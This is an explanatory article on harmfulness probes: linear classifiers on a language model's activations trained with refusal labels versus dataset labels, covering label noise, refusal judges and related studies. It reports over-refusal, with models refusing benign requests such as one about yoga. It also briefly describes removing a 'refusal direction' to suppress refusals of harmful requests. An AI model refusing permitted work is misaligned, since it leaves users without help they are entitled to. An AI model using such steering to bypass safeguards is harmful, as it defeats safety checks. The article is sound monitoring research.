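# Using a Language Model's Own Refusals as Labels for Harmfulness Probes

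## What a harmfulness probe is and why its labels matter

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request, and estimates whether the request is harmful. Its main attraction is that it requires little extra data or computation. The model computes the activations anyway, and according to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probe additionally needs a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such probes for production safeguards, where they score an exchange token by token while the model is still generating its answer.

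The labels for a probe's training examples can come from outside the model or from the model's own behaviour. A dataset label comes from outside, for example from an annotator's judgement or the prompt's inclusion in a published collection of harmful requests. To get a refusal label, the researcher sends the prompt to the probed model and labels it harmful if the model refuses. This avoids the need for annotation, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests should be a fair guide to which requests are harmful. But chat models also refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. The two labels disagree on those prompts, so it is unclear what a probe trained on refusal labels detects.

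### From a prompt to a vector

A programmer who wants to stop a running program might ask a language model, "How do I kill a Python process?" The question is a variant of a prompt from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite of safe requests that look unsafe. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This question becomes about eight tokens, roughly one for each word and one for the question mark, though the exact split varies from model to model.

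Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, and that the markers indicate the structure of the conversation. For many models, the template puts one marker before the request to open the user's turn, another after it to close the turn, and then a few tokens to open the assistant's turn. Without these last tokens, such a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

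At every token position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer of the network reads from the vector and adds its own result back in. For the token at position t and layer l, the update is

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attn(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

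Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, h has 4,096 coordinates. A probe usually takes this vector as input, at a layer and position the researcher picks.

The choice of position matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, the vector at "kill" cannot reflect the words "Python process", which come later. The question mark, the final token of the user's request, is the first position whose vector can reflect the whole request. It is called the last instruction token. The template's closing tokens follow, and the final one, just before the reply begins, is called the last template token.

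The model can use every word of the request at both the last instruction token and the last template token, but it has to produce different things next. The last instruction token, such as a question mark, is followed by a template marker that is the same for every request. The first word of the reply follows the last template token, so the vector there has to contain the information that leads the model to begin with "Sorry" or with a helpful answer. One would expect a coming refusal to show most clearly there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) go further in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, arguing that models mainly encode harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token.

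Researchers have no standard choice of which activations to probe. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, mostly use the last token's activations at the last layer. Tsatsos feeds in the raw prompt without a chat template and averages the vectors of its last eight tokens, which for the Python question would be roughly the entire request. Two papers that both report on "a probe of the model's activations" may therefore have measured different things.

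### How the probe works

A linear probe takes the chosen vector x and computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each coordinate of x by the corresponding weight in w, sums the products and adds an offset b. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, which can be treated as the probability that the request is harmful. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The vector w defines a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. The probe's output depends only on how far x lies along that direction, so the parts of x at right angles to w have no effect on it.

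Training chooses w and b so that p is high for prompts labelled 1 and low for prompts labelled 0. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is −log p for a prompt labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a prompt labelled 0. A p of 0.88 therefore gives a penalty of 0.13 when the label is 1 and 2.13 when it is 0. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the average penalty stops falling. The problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. This method is called logistic regression.

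The language model stays frozen throughout. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016), who worked on image classifiers, compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places in a network without influencing it. Instead of training w with an optimiser, some researchers average the activations of each class and use the difference between the two averages, called the difference-in-means direction.

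XSTest contains 450 prompts, and the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Accuracy on the training prompts therefore doesn't show whether a probe has learned to detect harmfulness, so researchers test it on prompts they held back from training.

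### How researchers score it

Accuracy is the share of held-out prompts on which the probe's prediction matches the label at a fixed threshold, commonly p = 0.5. It is easy to interpret, but it can be misleadingly high when most prompts belong to one class. If nine in ten prompts are benign, a classifier that predicts benign for every prompt is 90% accurate.

Most papers therefore also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots the share of harmful prompts the probe catches against the share of benign prompts it wrongly flags, at every threshold. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, more usefully describes the area as the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

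Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign prompts 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a benign prompt, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 50%, since the probe misses the harmful prompt at 0.4 and flags the benign one at 0.6.

Both measures compare the probe's scores only with the labels. If the labels record refusals, an AUROC of 0.98 means that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one 98% of the time. It measures how well the probe detects harm only to the extent that the model refused the harmful prompts in the test set and answered the harmless ones.

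### What the labels can teach

The probe is trained only on vectors and their labels, so it can learn any direction that separates the labels, whether or not that direction represents the intended concept. In one training step, the optimiser changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x, where y is the label. Suppose the probed model refuses the Python question and p is 0.5. Under the refusal label, y is 1, so the step moves w in the direction of x and raises the score for similar prompts. Under the dataset label, y is 0, so the same prompt and activations move w equally far in the opposite direction, which lowers the score.

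How much this matters depends on how many such prompts there are. Crossing the two labels sorts all prompts into four pools:

| Pool | Example | Dataset label | Refusal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | A blunt request for help in injuring someone, which the model turns down | 1 | 1 |
| Answered harmful | A request for help in deceiving a relative out of money, phrased mildly enough that the model complies | 1 | 0 |
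| Refused benign | "How do I kill a Python process?", when the model reacts as though to a threat | 0 | 1 |
| Answered benign | "Give three tips for staying healthy" | 0 | 0 |

Which pool a prompt belongs to depends on the model as well as the prompt. If one model refuses the Python question and another answers it, the question falls in a different pool for each model, even though its dataset label is the same. Refusing a benign prompt is called over-refusal, though Röttger and colleagues call it exaggerated safety.

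If the answered harmful and refused benign pools are empty, the dataset labels and the refusal labels are identical, and so are the two probes trained on them. Small pools cause nearly the same problem. In a set of 1,000 prompts with 480 refused harmful, 20 answered harmful, 15 refused benign and 485 answered benign, the labels disagree on only 35 prompts. A probe that perfectly tracked either set of labels would still score 96.5% against the other, so a high score wouldn't show which one the probe had learned.

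Earlier work on probes describes the same general problem. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language research, notes that datasets are imperfect proxies for the tasks they represent. The review also notes that a successful probe shows that a model's activations correlate with a property, but does not show whether the model uses that property to produce its output.

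Dataset labels also involve refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines its positive label as the presence of harmful content "requiring refusal", and Röttger and colleagues describe their safe prompts as ones that well-calibrated models should not refuse. Both definitions depend on whether a model should refuse. A refusal label instead records whether a particular model did refuse under a particular template, so the model's mistakes enter the training data.

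### Harm, refusal or wording

A probe trained on refusals may detect harmfulness. Since the probe's only input is activations, this means it detects the model's internal representation of a request as harmful, which may be wrong. On this view, harmfulness is the main thing refused prompts have in common, so a linear classifier will learn to detect it despite a few stray labels. Such a probe would give the Python question a low score even though the model refused it.

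The probe may instead detect the model's decision to refuse. The labels record this decision, so if the activations already encode the coming refusal, training is likely to make the probe use it. The probe would then predict the model's behaviour. It would flag the Python question whenever the model was about to refuse it, and it would miss a harmful request that the model was about to answer, which is when a monitor is most needed.

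The last candidate is the wording of the prompt. Harmful requests in the public datasets tend to share a vocabulary and a manner of asking, and activations contain a lot of information about both. Wang and colleagues identify two likely features: trigger words and instructional patterns, meaning phrasing typical of a request for instructions. A probe that relied on wording would flag the Python question because of "kill", even in a model that readily answers it.

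These answers can all be partly true at the same time, since one direction w can pick up some of each. They are also harder to tell apart than the Python question suggests. If the model refuses that question because of the word "kill", a probe that detects refusal and a probe that detects alarming wording will both flag it, while a probe that detects harm will not. Distinguishing refusal from wording requires prompts that contain the same alarming words but get a different response from the model.

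### What a text-only baseline is for

Wording is the only candidate that a researcher can examine without looking inside the model. A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, but using the prompt's text instead of the model's activations. A typical version counts the words in each prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression. It represents the Python question by words such as "kill", "Python" and "process", without their order. Tsatsos also tries pairs of adjacent words, runs of three to five characters, and prompt length alone.

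A probe has to outperform the baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a word-statistics classifier as a lower bound on performance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this a formal requirement, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both a prompt-text classifier and always guessing the more common label. The probe's contribution is its margin, in percentage points, over the more accurate of the two.

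The choice of prompts determines how demanding the comparison is. If every harmful prompt in a set mentions weapons and every benign one mentions recipes, a classifier using only word counts will score almost perfectly, leaving the probe little room to do better. XSTest makes the comparison harder by pairing its safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. The unsafe counterpart of the Python question keeps the verb but replaces the process with a person.

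A probe that only matches the word-count baseline may still detect something deeper than words, but its score gives no reason to think so. Beating the baseline is weaker evidence than it sounds, because word counts discard most of the word order, so a probe could score higher by detecting phrasing. Even a wide margin doesn't suggest that the probe detects harm rather than refusal, since the model's internal state also contains information about a coming refusal. A probe could beat every word-count baseline by detecting that refusal and still raise a false alarm on the Python process example.

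## How refusal labels are made and where they go wrong

To get a refusal label, a researcher has to run the model and judge its reply, so the label depends on more than the prompt. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, define a refusal as a property of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's output taken together. Whether the model should have refused is a separate question, which depends only on the system prompt and the messages. They leave that question aside because it requires ethical judgement, and a refusal label doesn't answer it either.

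### Four labelling schemes

The two basic labelling schemes are dataset labels and refusal labels. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used refusal labels to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would refuse under greedy decoding, where a model always picks its most likely next token. They fitted a logistic classifier to the residual stream at the last template token and calibrated it on greedy replies that WildGuard, a model that judges refusals, had labelled. Refusal labels suit this purpose exactly because the aim was to predict refusal.

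Filtered labels come from a set that keeps only the harmful prompts a model refused and the benign prompts it answered. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, apply such a filter to the harmful half of their data. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their training set has 100 harmful instructions, all of which the model refuses, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. From these they computed a difference-in-means direction by the method of Arditi and colleagues (2024) and called it the refusal direction. The filter suited their experiment because they measured how often steering turned a refusal into compliance, which requires prompts that the model refuses without steering. But computing a "harmfulness direction" from the same 200 prompts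 would give the same vector.

A graded label is the share of sampled replies that refuse. If a model refuses in 14 of 20 replies to one prompt, the label is 0.7. The cross-entropy penalty extends to such labels as

−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p)

where r is the share of refusals and p is the probe's output. The penalty is smallest when p equals r, so a probe trained this way estimates how often the model refuses.

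The schemes treat the four pools differently. The graded values here are invented for illustration:

| Pool | Dataset label | Refusal label | Filtered label | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Answered harmful | 1 | 0 | dropped | 0.2 |
| Refused benign | 0 | 1 | dropped | 0.7 |
| Answered benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why filtered data cannot separate harm from refusal

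Filtering out every prompt whose label is in doubt removes all the harmful prompts the model answered and all the benign prompts it refused, so the remaining dataset labels and refusal labels are identical. Training a harm probe is then the same calculation as training a refusal probe, with the same loss for every possible w and b. Changing the loss function can't make the probe favour one concept over the other, and neither can a larger sample that goes through the same filter. Testing on held-out prompts can't distinguish the two concepts either if those prompts are filtered too.

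When filtering leaves only harmful prompts the model refuses and benign prompts it answers, the labels match both harmfulness and refusal, so they can't determine which concept the probe learns. Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for a coming refusal. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones, and the second is 3 for prompts the model will refuse and −3 for prompts it will answer. The filtered training set then contains only the points (1, 3), labelled 1, and (−1, −3), labelled 0. If the probe's weight vector w starts at zero, every training step adds some multiple of one of these two vectors, so w always points along (1, 3) and gives refusal three times as much weight as harmfulness.

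With equal numbers of both points, the offset stays at zero and the probe's score is proportional to the harmfulness coordinate plus three times the refusal coordinate, so the probe works as a refusal detector. It passes an answered harmful prompt at (1, −3) as benign, with a score of 1 − 9 = −8, and flags a refused benign prompt at (−1, 3), with a score of −1 + 9 = +8.

With the sizes swapped, so that harmfulness is ±3 and refusal is ±1, the labels stay the same but w points along (3, 1). The answered harmful prompt, at (3, −1), now scores +8 and the refused benign one scores −8, so the probe is a harm detector. The same filtered labels can therefore produce a harm detector or a refusal detector, depending on which property has the larger effect on the activations at the chosen layer and token. If Zhao and colleagues are right that models encode the two properties mainly at different tokens,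 moving the probe by a few tokens could change which property it detects.

Real activations also reflect the prompt's wording, so the probe will usually learn a mixture of signals. Its score on filtered test prompts doesn't show how much each signal contributes.

### What a perfect refusal predictor would catch

Refusal labels without a filter do distinguish the two concepts, but they make refusal the target. Suppose training succeeds completely, and the probe flags exactly the prompts that the model refuses. Its performance as a harm detector then follows directly:

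sensitivity = share of harmful prompts flagged = refusal rate on harmful prompts

false-positive rate = share of benign prompts flagged = over-refusal rate

In the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, the model refused 480 of 500 harmful prompts and 15 of 500 benign ones, so the probe's sensitivity would be 96% and its false-positive rate 3%. Over-refusal does more damage in ordinary use than on this balanced set, because harmful requests are rarer. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the probe would flag 96 of them and 297 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about three in four flags would be false.

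Refusal rates on harmful prompts are often well below 96%. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Qwen 3 8B refused in 92.5% of its replies and Gemma 3 12B in 78.5%. A probe that predicted refusal perfectly would therefore miss about one harmful case in thirteen on the Qwen model and more than one in five on the Gemma model.

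The rate also varies with the kind of harm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 prompts that a safety classifier had marked unsafe. The models failed to comply 95% of the time for violent crimes but only 47% of the time for specialised advice, such as unqualified medical or legal guidance. A perfect predictor of these refusals would therefore catch nearly all the unsafe requests about violent crimes but miss about half of those for specialised advice.

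If a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts and a probe catches 99% of them while rarely flagging benign ones, the probe must be flagging at least 19% of the harmful prompts even though the model answers them. It therefore can't be a pure refusal detector, whatever labels it was trained on. Checking this requires test prompts from all four pools.

### Two boundaries in the same activations

An early study, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), fitted both kinds of label to one set of activations to find out how safety prompts work. A safety prompt is text placed before the user's request that tells the model to behave safely. It might help the model recognise harmful requests, or it might only make the model more likely to refuse any request.

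To keep wording from determining the result, they had gpt-3.5-turbo write requests in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, both in the form "How to X" with the same verb. One pair covers how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped every pair whose harmless request gpt-3.5-turbo refused, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. This left 100 harmful requests averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8. Because the filter was partial and used a different model's refusals, the models under study could still refuse some of the harmless requests.

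They ran eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters on these requests, with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and sampled 20 replies each time. From each input they took the last template token's vector at the top layer. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and described each vector by its position g(x) along the first four. Two logistic regressions took these same four numbers as input:

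harmfulness score = w_h · g(x) + b_h

refusal score = w_r · g(x) + b_r

They fitted the harmfulness regression to dataset labels and the refusal regression to graded labels, the share of the 20 replies that refused.

Harmful and harmless requests were already largely separable without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably widen the gap. Safety prompts moved the vectors of both kinds of request in similar directions, usually with a component towards the refusal side of the refusal boundary. For Llama 2 Chat, Meta's standard safety prompt raised the share of harmless requests refused from 4% to 21%. The prompts changed how readily the models refused without changing how well they distinguished harmful from harmless requests, so the refusal labels used to train a probe would have varied with the prompt.

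Zheng and colleagues then used the two boundaries to improve the safety prompts. They treated a prompt as a set of adjustable numbers and trained it with two main loss terms. One term raised the refusal score for harmful requests and lowered it for harmless ones, and the other did the same with the harmfulness score. With a handwritten safety prompt, the eight models complied with 9.8% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, a separate set of 100 harmful questions. Training with both terms cut this to 1.6%. Compliance was 1.8% without the harmfulness term and 7.8% without the refusal term.

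Shifting activations along the harmfulness boundary therefore changed the models' behavior little, while shifting them along the refusal boundary changed it a lot. This is good evidence that the two sets of labels produced different directions. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because the top layer's vector at the last template token feeds directly into the choice of the reply's first word, so a direction tied to refusal should have an unusually strong effect there.

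For harmless requests, they identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". They found this unreliable for harmful requests, because models refused in too many different ways and sometimes opened with a refusal phrase before complying. For those requests they used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and counted every safe reply as a refusal. The phrase search misses refusals of harmless requests that are worded unusually, and the Llama Guard rule counts safe but useless replies to harmful requests as refusals. Both errors bring the refusal labels closer to the dataset labels, so the true difference between the two boundaries may be larger than the fitted one.

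### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

Phrase matching is still the labelling method that needs the least compute. A script searches each reply for stock phrases and counts any match as a refusal. Yang and colleagues tested it on 50 replies to harmful instructions that they had labelled by hand. It agreed with the human labels on 68% of the replies, getting every compliant reply right but catching only 36% of the refusals (9 of 25). A Llama Guard classifier agreed on 86% of the replies and caught 84% of the refusals, but it also counted 12% of the compliant replies as refusals.

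Fifty replies is a small sample, but a larger check gave a similar result. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared methods on 200 replies from 32 models to requests for toxin designs. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mainly indirect ones. The gap was narrower in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which used replies to XSTest but left out the hardest cases by scoring each method only on replies where three human annotators agreed.

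| Source | Replies checked | Phrase matching, agreement with people | Model as judge, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 50, harmful instructions | 68% | 86% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200, toxin-design requests | 77.5% | 90% and 94% (two judges) |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | XSTest prompts | 90.0% | 96.3% |

Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 contained an apology, compared with at most 4% for models released in early 2026. A list built around "I'm sorry" would miss most of the newer models' refusals unless another of its phrases matched.

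Model judges catch more refusals, but they can also label a reply a refusal when it contains an answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the labels of two model judges with a human reader's on 100 replies, chosen largely because mistakes were likely. The judges agreed with each other but not with the reader on 8 replies, and on 7 of those they recorded a refusal where the reader saw compliance.

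*The Alignment Veto* (2025), which put survey questions about cultural values to 26 models, reports a much higher error rate. It detected refusals with a phrase search followed by a small judge model. Human annotators then reread 500 of the replies labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. In some, the model said it had no data on the question and then gave an estimate. The errors were concentrated in a few models that wrote long, hedged replies, so the same detector can label refusals accurately for one probed model and poorly for another.

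How much these errors harm a probe depends on where they fall. Let q(x) be the chance that the model refuses a prompt with activations x. Let s be the share of refusals that the detector catches and f the share of compliant replies that it wrongly counts as refusals. If s and f are the same for all prompts, the chance that a prompt gets the label 1 is

f + (s − f) · q(x)

For the phrase list that Yang and colleagues tested, s is 0.36 and f is 0, so even a prompt that the model always refuses has only a 36% chance of being labeled 1. A probe that learned these probabilities perfectly would never output more than 0.36, so it would flag nothing at the usual threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would fix this, because the formula rises with q(x) and the probe would still rank prompts in the right order. Its AUROC against true refusals would be unaffected for the same reason.

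That reassurance fails if the detector catches some kinds of refusal more easily than others, which seems likely. Li and colleagues found that models refused sexual and violent requests most explicitly and were least likely to offer substitute content for them. Phrase matching would probably catch a larger share of these refusals than of the gentler ones given to other requests. A probe trained on the resulting labels could learn which topics draw a blunt reply, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

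### Replies that partly refuse

Some replies don't fit either label. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu et al., 2025) describes partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and contains no refusal statement. The paper's user study counts such replies as a form of refusal, but matching against a list of refusal phrases would label them as compliance.

Li and colleagues judge a reply by whether it delivers what the user asked for, so a reply that opens with a refusal and then completes the task counts as compliance. By this rule, 4% of their replies complied partly, and 10% of the refusals were implicit, meaning that the reader had to infer them. The rule seems easy to apply, since two annotators agreed on all 100 replies they both coded, and GPT-5.5 as judge matched the final human labels on 95.

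Vaguer instructions leave judges more room to disagree. Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, sort the same 35,005 replies into refusals, partial answers and compliance under the same instructions. The Llama judge labeled 87% as refusals and the Claude judge 80%. In the most common disagreement, which covered 1,580 replies, the Llama judge labeled the reply a refusal and the Claude judge labeled it a partial answer.

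Labels for a binary probe must count partial answers as either refusals or compliance, and the choice changes how well a perfect refusal predictor could detect harm. Gemma 3 12B refused outright in 78.5% of its replies to Larsen's harmful prompts and answered partly in another 14.4%. The predictor's sensitivity to harm is therefore 78.5% if partial answers count as compliance and 92.9% if they count as refusals.

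### One prompt, several replies

Even a perfect judge would leave some error in the labels, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Chat models usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Larsen collected 20 replies per prompt from each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases.

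Part of this instability comes from the partial category. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label under the three-way scheme, but 11.4% did when partial answers counted as refusals. The judge also causes some of the instability. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply all five times to 154 prompts at temperature zero, but the Claude judge labeled those identical replies inconsistently for 9 of the prompts.

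A probe cannot predict this kind of variation. The model computes the vector at the last template token before it picks the first word of its reply, so the same vector can get the label 1 in one run and 0 in the next. If the model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, the best possible probe outputs 0.7 for that prompt, and its prediction of a refusal is still wrong for about 30% of labels taken from a single reply.

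The amount of noise varies with the type of harmful request. In Larsen's data, requests involving copyrighted material were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while no self-harm request was that unstable. Single-reply labels are therefore least reliable on the kinds of request that people might also disagree about calling harmful.

Greedy decoding makes labels more repeatable, but it hides how close a decision was. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten more replies to each at temperature 2.0, which is unusually high. For 14.5% to 38% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. Under greedy decoding, these prompts get the same label of 1 as prompts the model refused all ten times.

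Graded labels keep that difference, but they require generating and judging every reply. They also have sampling error. With n replies and a true refusal rate r, the standard error of the measured share of refusals is √(r(1 − r)/n). For 20 replies and a true rate of 0.5, it is about 0.11, so a prompt that the model refuses half the time could easily get a label of 0.4 or 0.6.

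## The case for refusal as a usable label of harm

Refusal labels remain attractive despite these errors because annotating harm takes a lot of human work. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, required 12 annotators and 86,736 annotations, at least three per item, plus an audit of 10–15% of each batch. Refusal labels need no annotators because they come from the probed model's own replies.

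Some refusal labels don't require a full reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) estimates the chance of a refusal from the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Google's Gemma models usually open a refusal with "I cannot", so a high probability for "I" signals a refusal. The model computes these probabilities in the same pass that produces the probe's input, so the label takes almost no extra compute.

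People also agree more about refusals than about harm. For *WildGuard* (2024), three annotators judged each of 1,725 prompts and its reply. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 on whether the reply was a refusal and 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful.

Refusal labels also adapt to the model's instructions. If a developer's system prompt tells a model to decline questions about medication, the labels for those questions change without anyone rewriting an annotation guide. The sensitivity to safety prompts that Zheng and colleagues measured is therefore an advantage, as long as "harmful" means whatever the deployment should refuse.

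### How far refusals agree with harm

On ordinary prompts, whether a model refuses mostly matches whether the request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that chat models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and typically answered 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model with a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models.

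Refusals match dataset harm labels fairly well even when the prompts include tests of over-refusal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on requests that included prompts from two such tests, XSTest and OR-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the harmful requests and refused 17.2% of the benign ones. Qwen3 8B complied with 1.6% of the harmful requests and refused 6.3% of the benign ones. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, refusal labels would match the dataset labels on about 91% of prompts for Llama and 96% for Qwen.

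The remaining errors may not matter much, for the same reason that evenly spread mistakes in detecting refusals leave a probe's ranking intact. Let h(x) be the chance that a request with activations x is harmful, a the model's refusal rate on harmful requests and b its over-refusal rate. If the model's mistakes depend on nothing else in x, the chance of a refusal is

P(refusal | x) = b + (a − b) · h(x)

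This chance rises with h(x) as long as a is larger than b, so a probe that learned it perfectly would rank requests in order of harmfulness. This is the best theoretical argument for refusal labels, but it holds only if the assumption about mistakes is true.

Labeling errors that depend on the severity of a request would have little effect on how a probe ranks requests by harmfulness. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) sorted 300 requests into five levels of harm and sent them to four models. Gondil reports that the models refused 0.3% of borderline requests and 57% of likely harmful ones. A probe trained on such refusals could still rank likely harmful requests above borderline ones, but at a threshold of 0.5 it could miss many of the likely harmful ones.

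Rewording a request usually does not change its refusal label. In Gondil's study, all wordings had the same outcome for 87–89% of requests with the two Claude models and 75% with GPT-5.2. Gondil also concludes that models are rarely undecided, since almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. That result is less informative because the study mostly used three wordings of each request, so the rate could usually only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and few requests could fall in that range.

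Agreement on single questions may not carry over to other uses of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests, but that when it worked as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated.

### The refusal direction

The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues made refusal look like an unusually simple signal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For training they used 128 harmful instructions, drawn from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and a 2023 competition dataset, and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca. At each layer l and each template token t after the instruction, they computed the difference-in-means direction

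r(l, t) = (1/128) Σ h(l, t) over harmful prompts − (1/128) Σ h(l, t) over harmless prompts

This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and token. They tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and chose the one that most strongly affected refusal while changing the model's other behaviour little.

Removing the chosen direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous. Both effects held across all five model families, which suggests that a linear probe could easily detect whatever the direction represents.

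Although Arditi and colleagues named it the refusal direction, they computed it from dataset labels. The two averages are over harmful and harmless instructions, regardless of how the model responded. The researchers used the models' behaviour only in later steps. According to an appendix, they filtered the validation and test prompts with the first-token estimate, dropping harmful prompts with an estimated refusal probability below 0.5 and harmless prompts with one above 0.5. The appendix describes no such filter for the training prompts. The name therefore reflects what the direction does to the model's replies, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

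This gives some support to refusal labels. If averages over harmful and harmless prompts produce a vector that controls refusal, harmfulness and refusal must overlap a good deal in the activations, and a probe trained on one label should detect much of the other. The yoga reply also fits this reading, because the model gave danger as its reason.

But the experiment could hardly have had a different result, because the training prompts were so clear-cut that the two labels would have agreed on almost all of them. Arditi and colleagues then picked the candidate with the most influence over refusal. This would favour a refusal signal over a harm signal if the activations contained both, as Zhao and colleagues argue they do.

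### A probe trained on actual refusals

Miao and colleagues trained their probe directly on refusals. They wanted to reduce over-refusal caused by emotional language, so they needed to find where the model's activations distinguish requests it will refuse from those it will answer. They took 256 benign and 256 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, XSTest, OR-Bench and HarmBench, using half for training and half for validation. Each request had two versions, one opening with a calm statement about the user's feelings and the other with a distressed one.

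Using only the calm versions, they fitted a logistic regression at every layer to separate refusals from compliance. On held-out requests, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.998 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.990 for Qwen3 8B at the last template token. The same layers gave 0.988 and 0.981 at the end of the user's turn, a few tokens earlier. A refusal was therefore almost as easy to predict at the end of the request as just before the reply.

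These scores are too high for a probe that detects only harm, if the model's mistakes are random. Suppose that the 256 training requests had the same refusal rates as the validation requests. For Llama, that would mean 128 refused harmful requests, 22 refused benign ones and 106 answered benign ones. A perfect harm detector would rank every harmful request above every benign one, but it could only guess which benign requests the model refused. Its expected AUROC against the refusal labels would be

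(128 × 1 + 22 × 0.5) / 150 ≈ 0.93

To reach 0.998, the probe would have to rank refused benign requests above answered benign ones in more than 98% of pairs. So the activations contained enough information to predict Llama's mistakes, and the probe learned to use it. By the same calculation, a perfect harm detector would score about 0.96 for Qwen, again below the probe's score.

A graded sense of harm could explain part of the excess, since a model is more likely to refuse a benign request that looks dangerous. The distressed versions help rule this out as the whole explanation, because they change the user's mood but not the task. A human and GPT-4o checked 64 pairs and found none in which the opening changed the request's aim or whether it was harmful.

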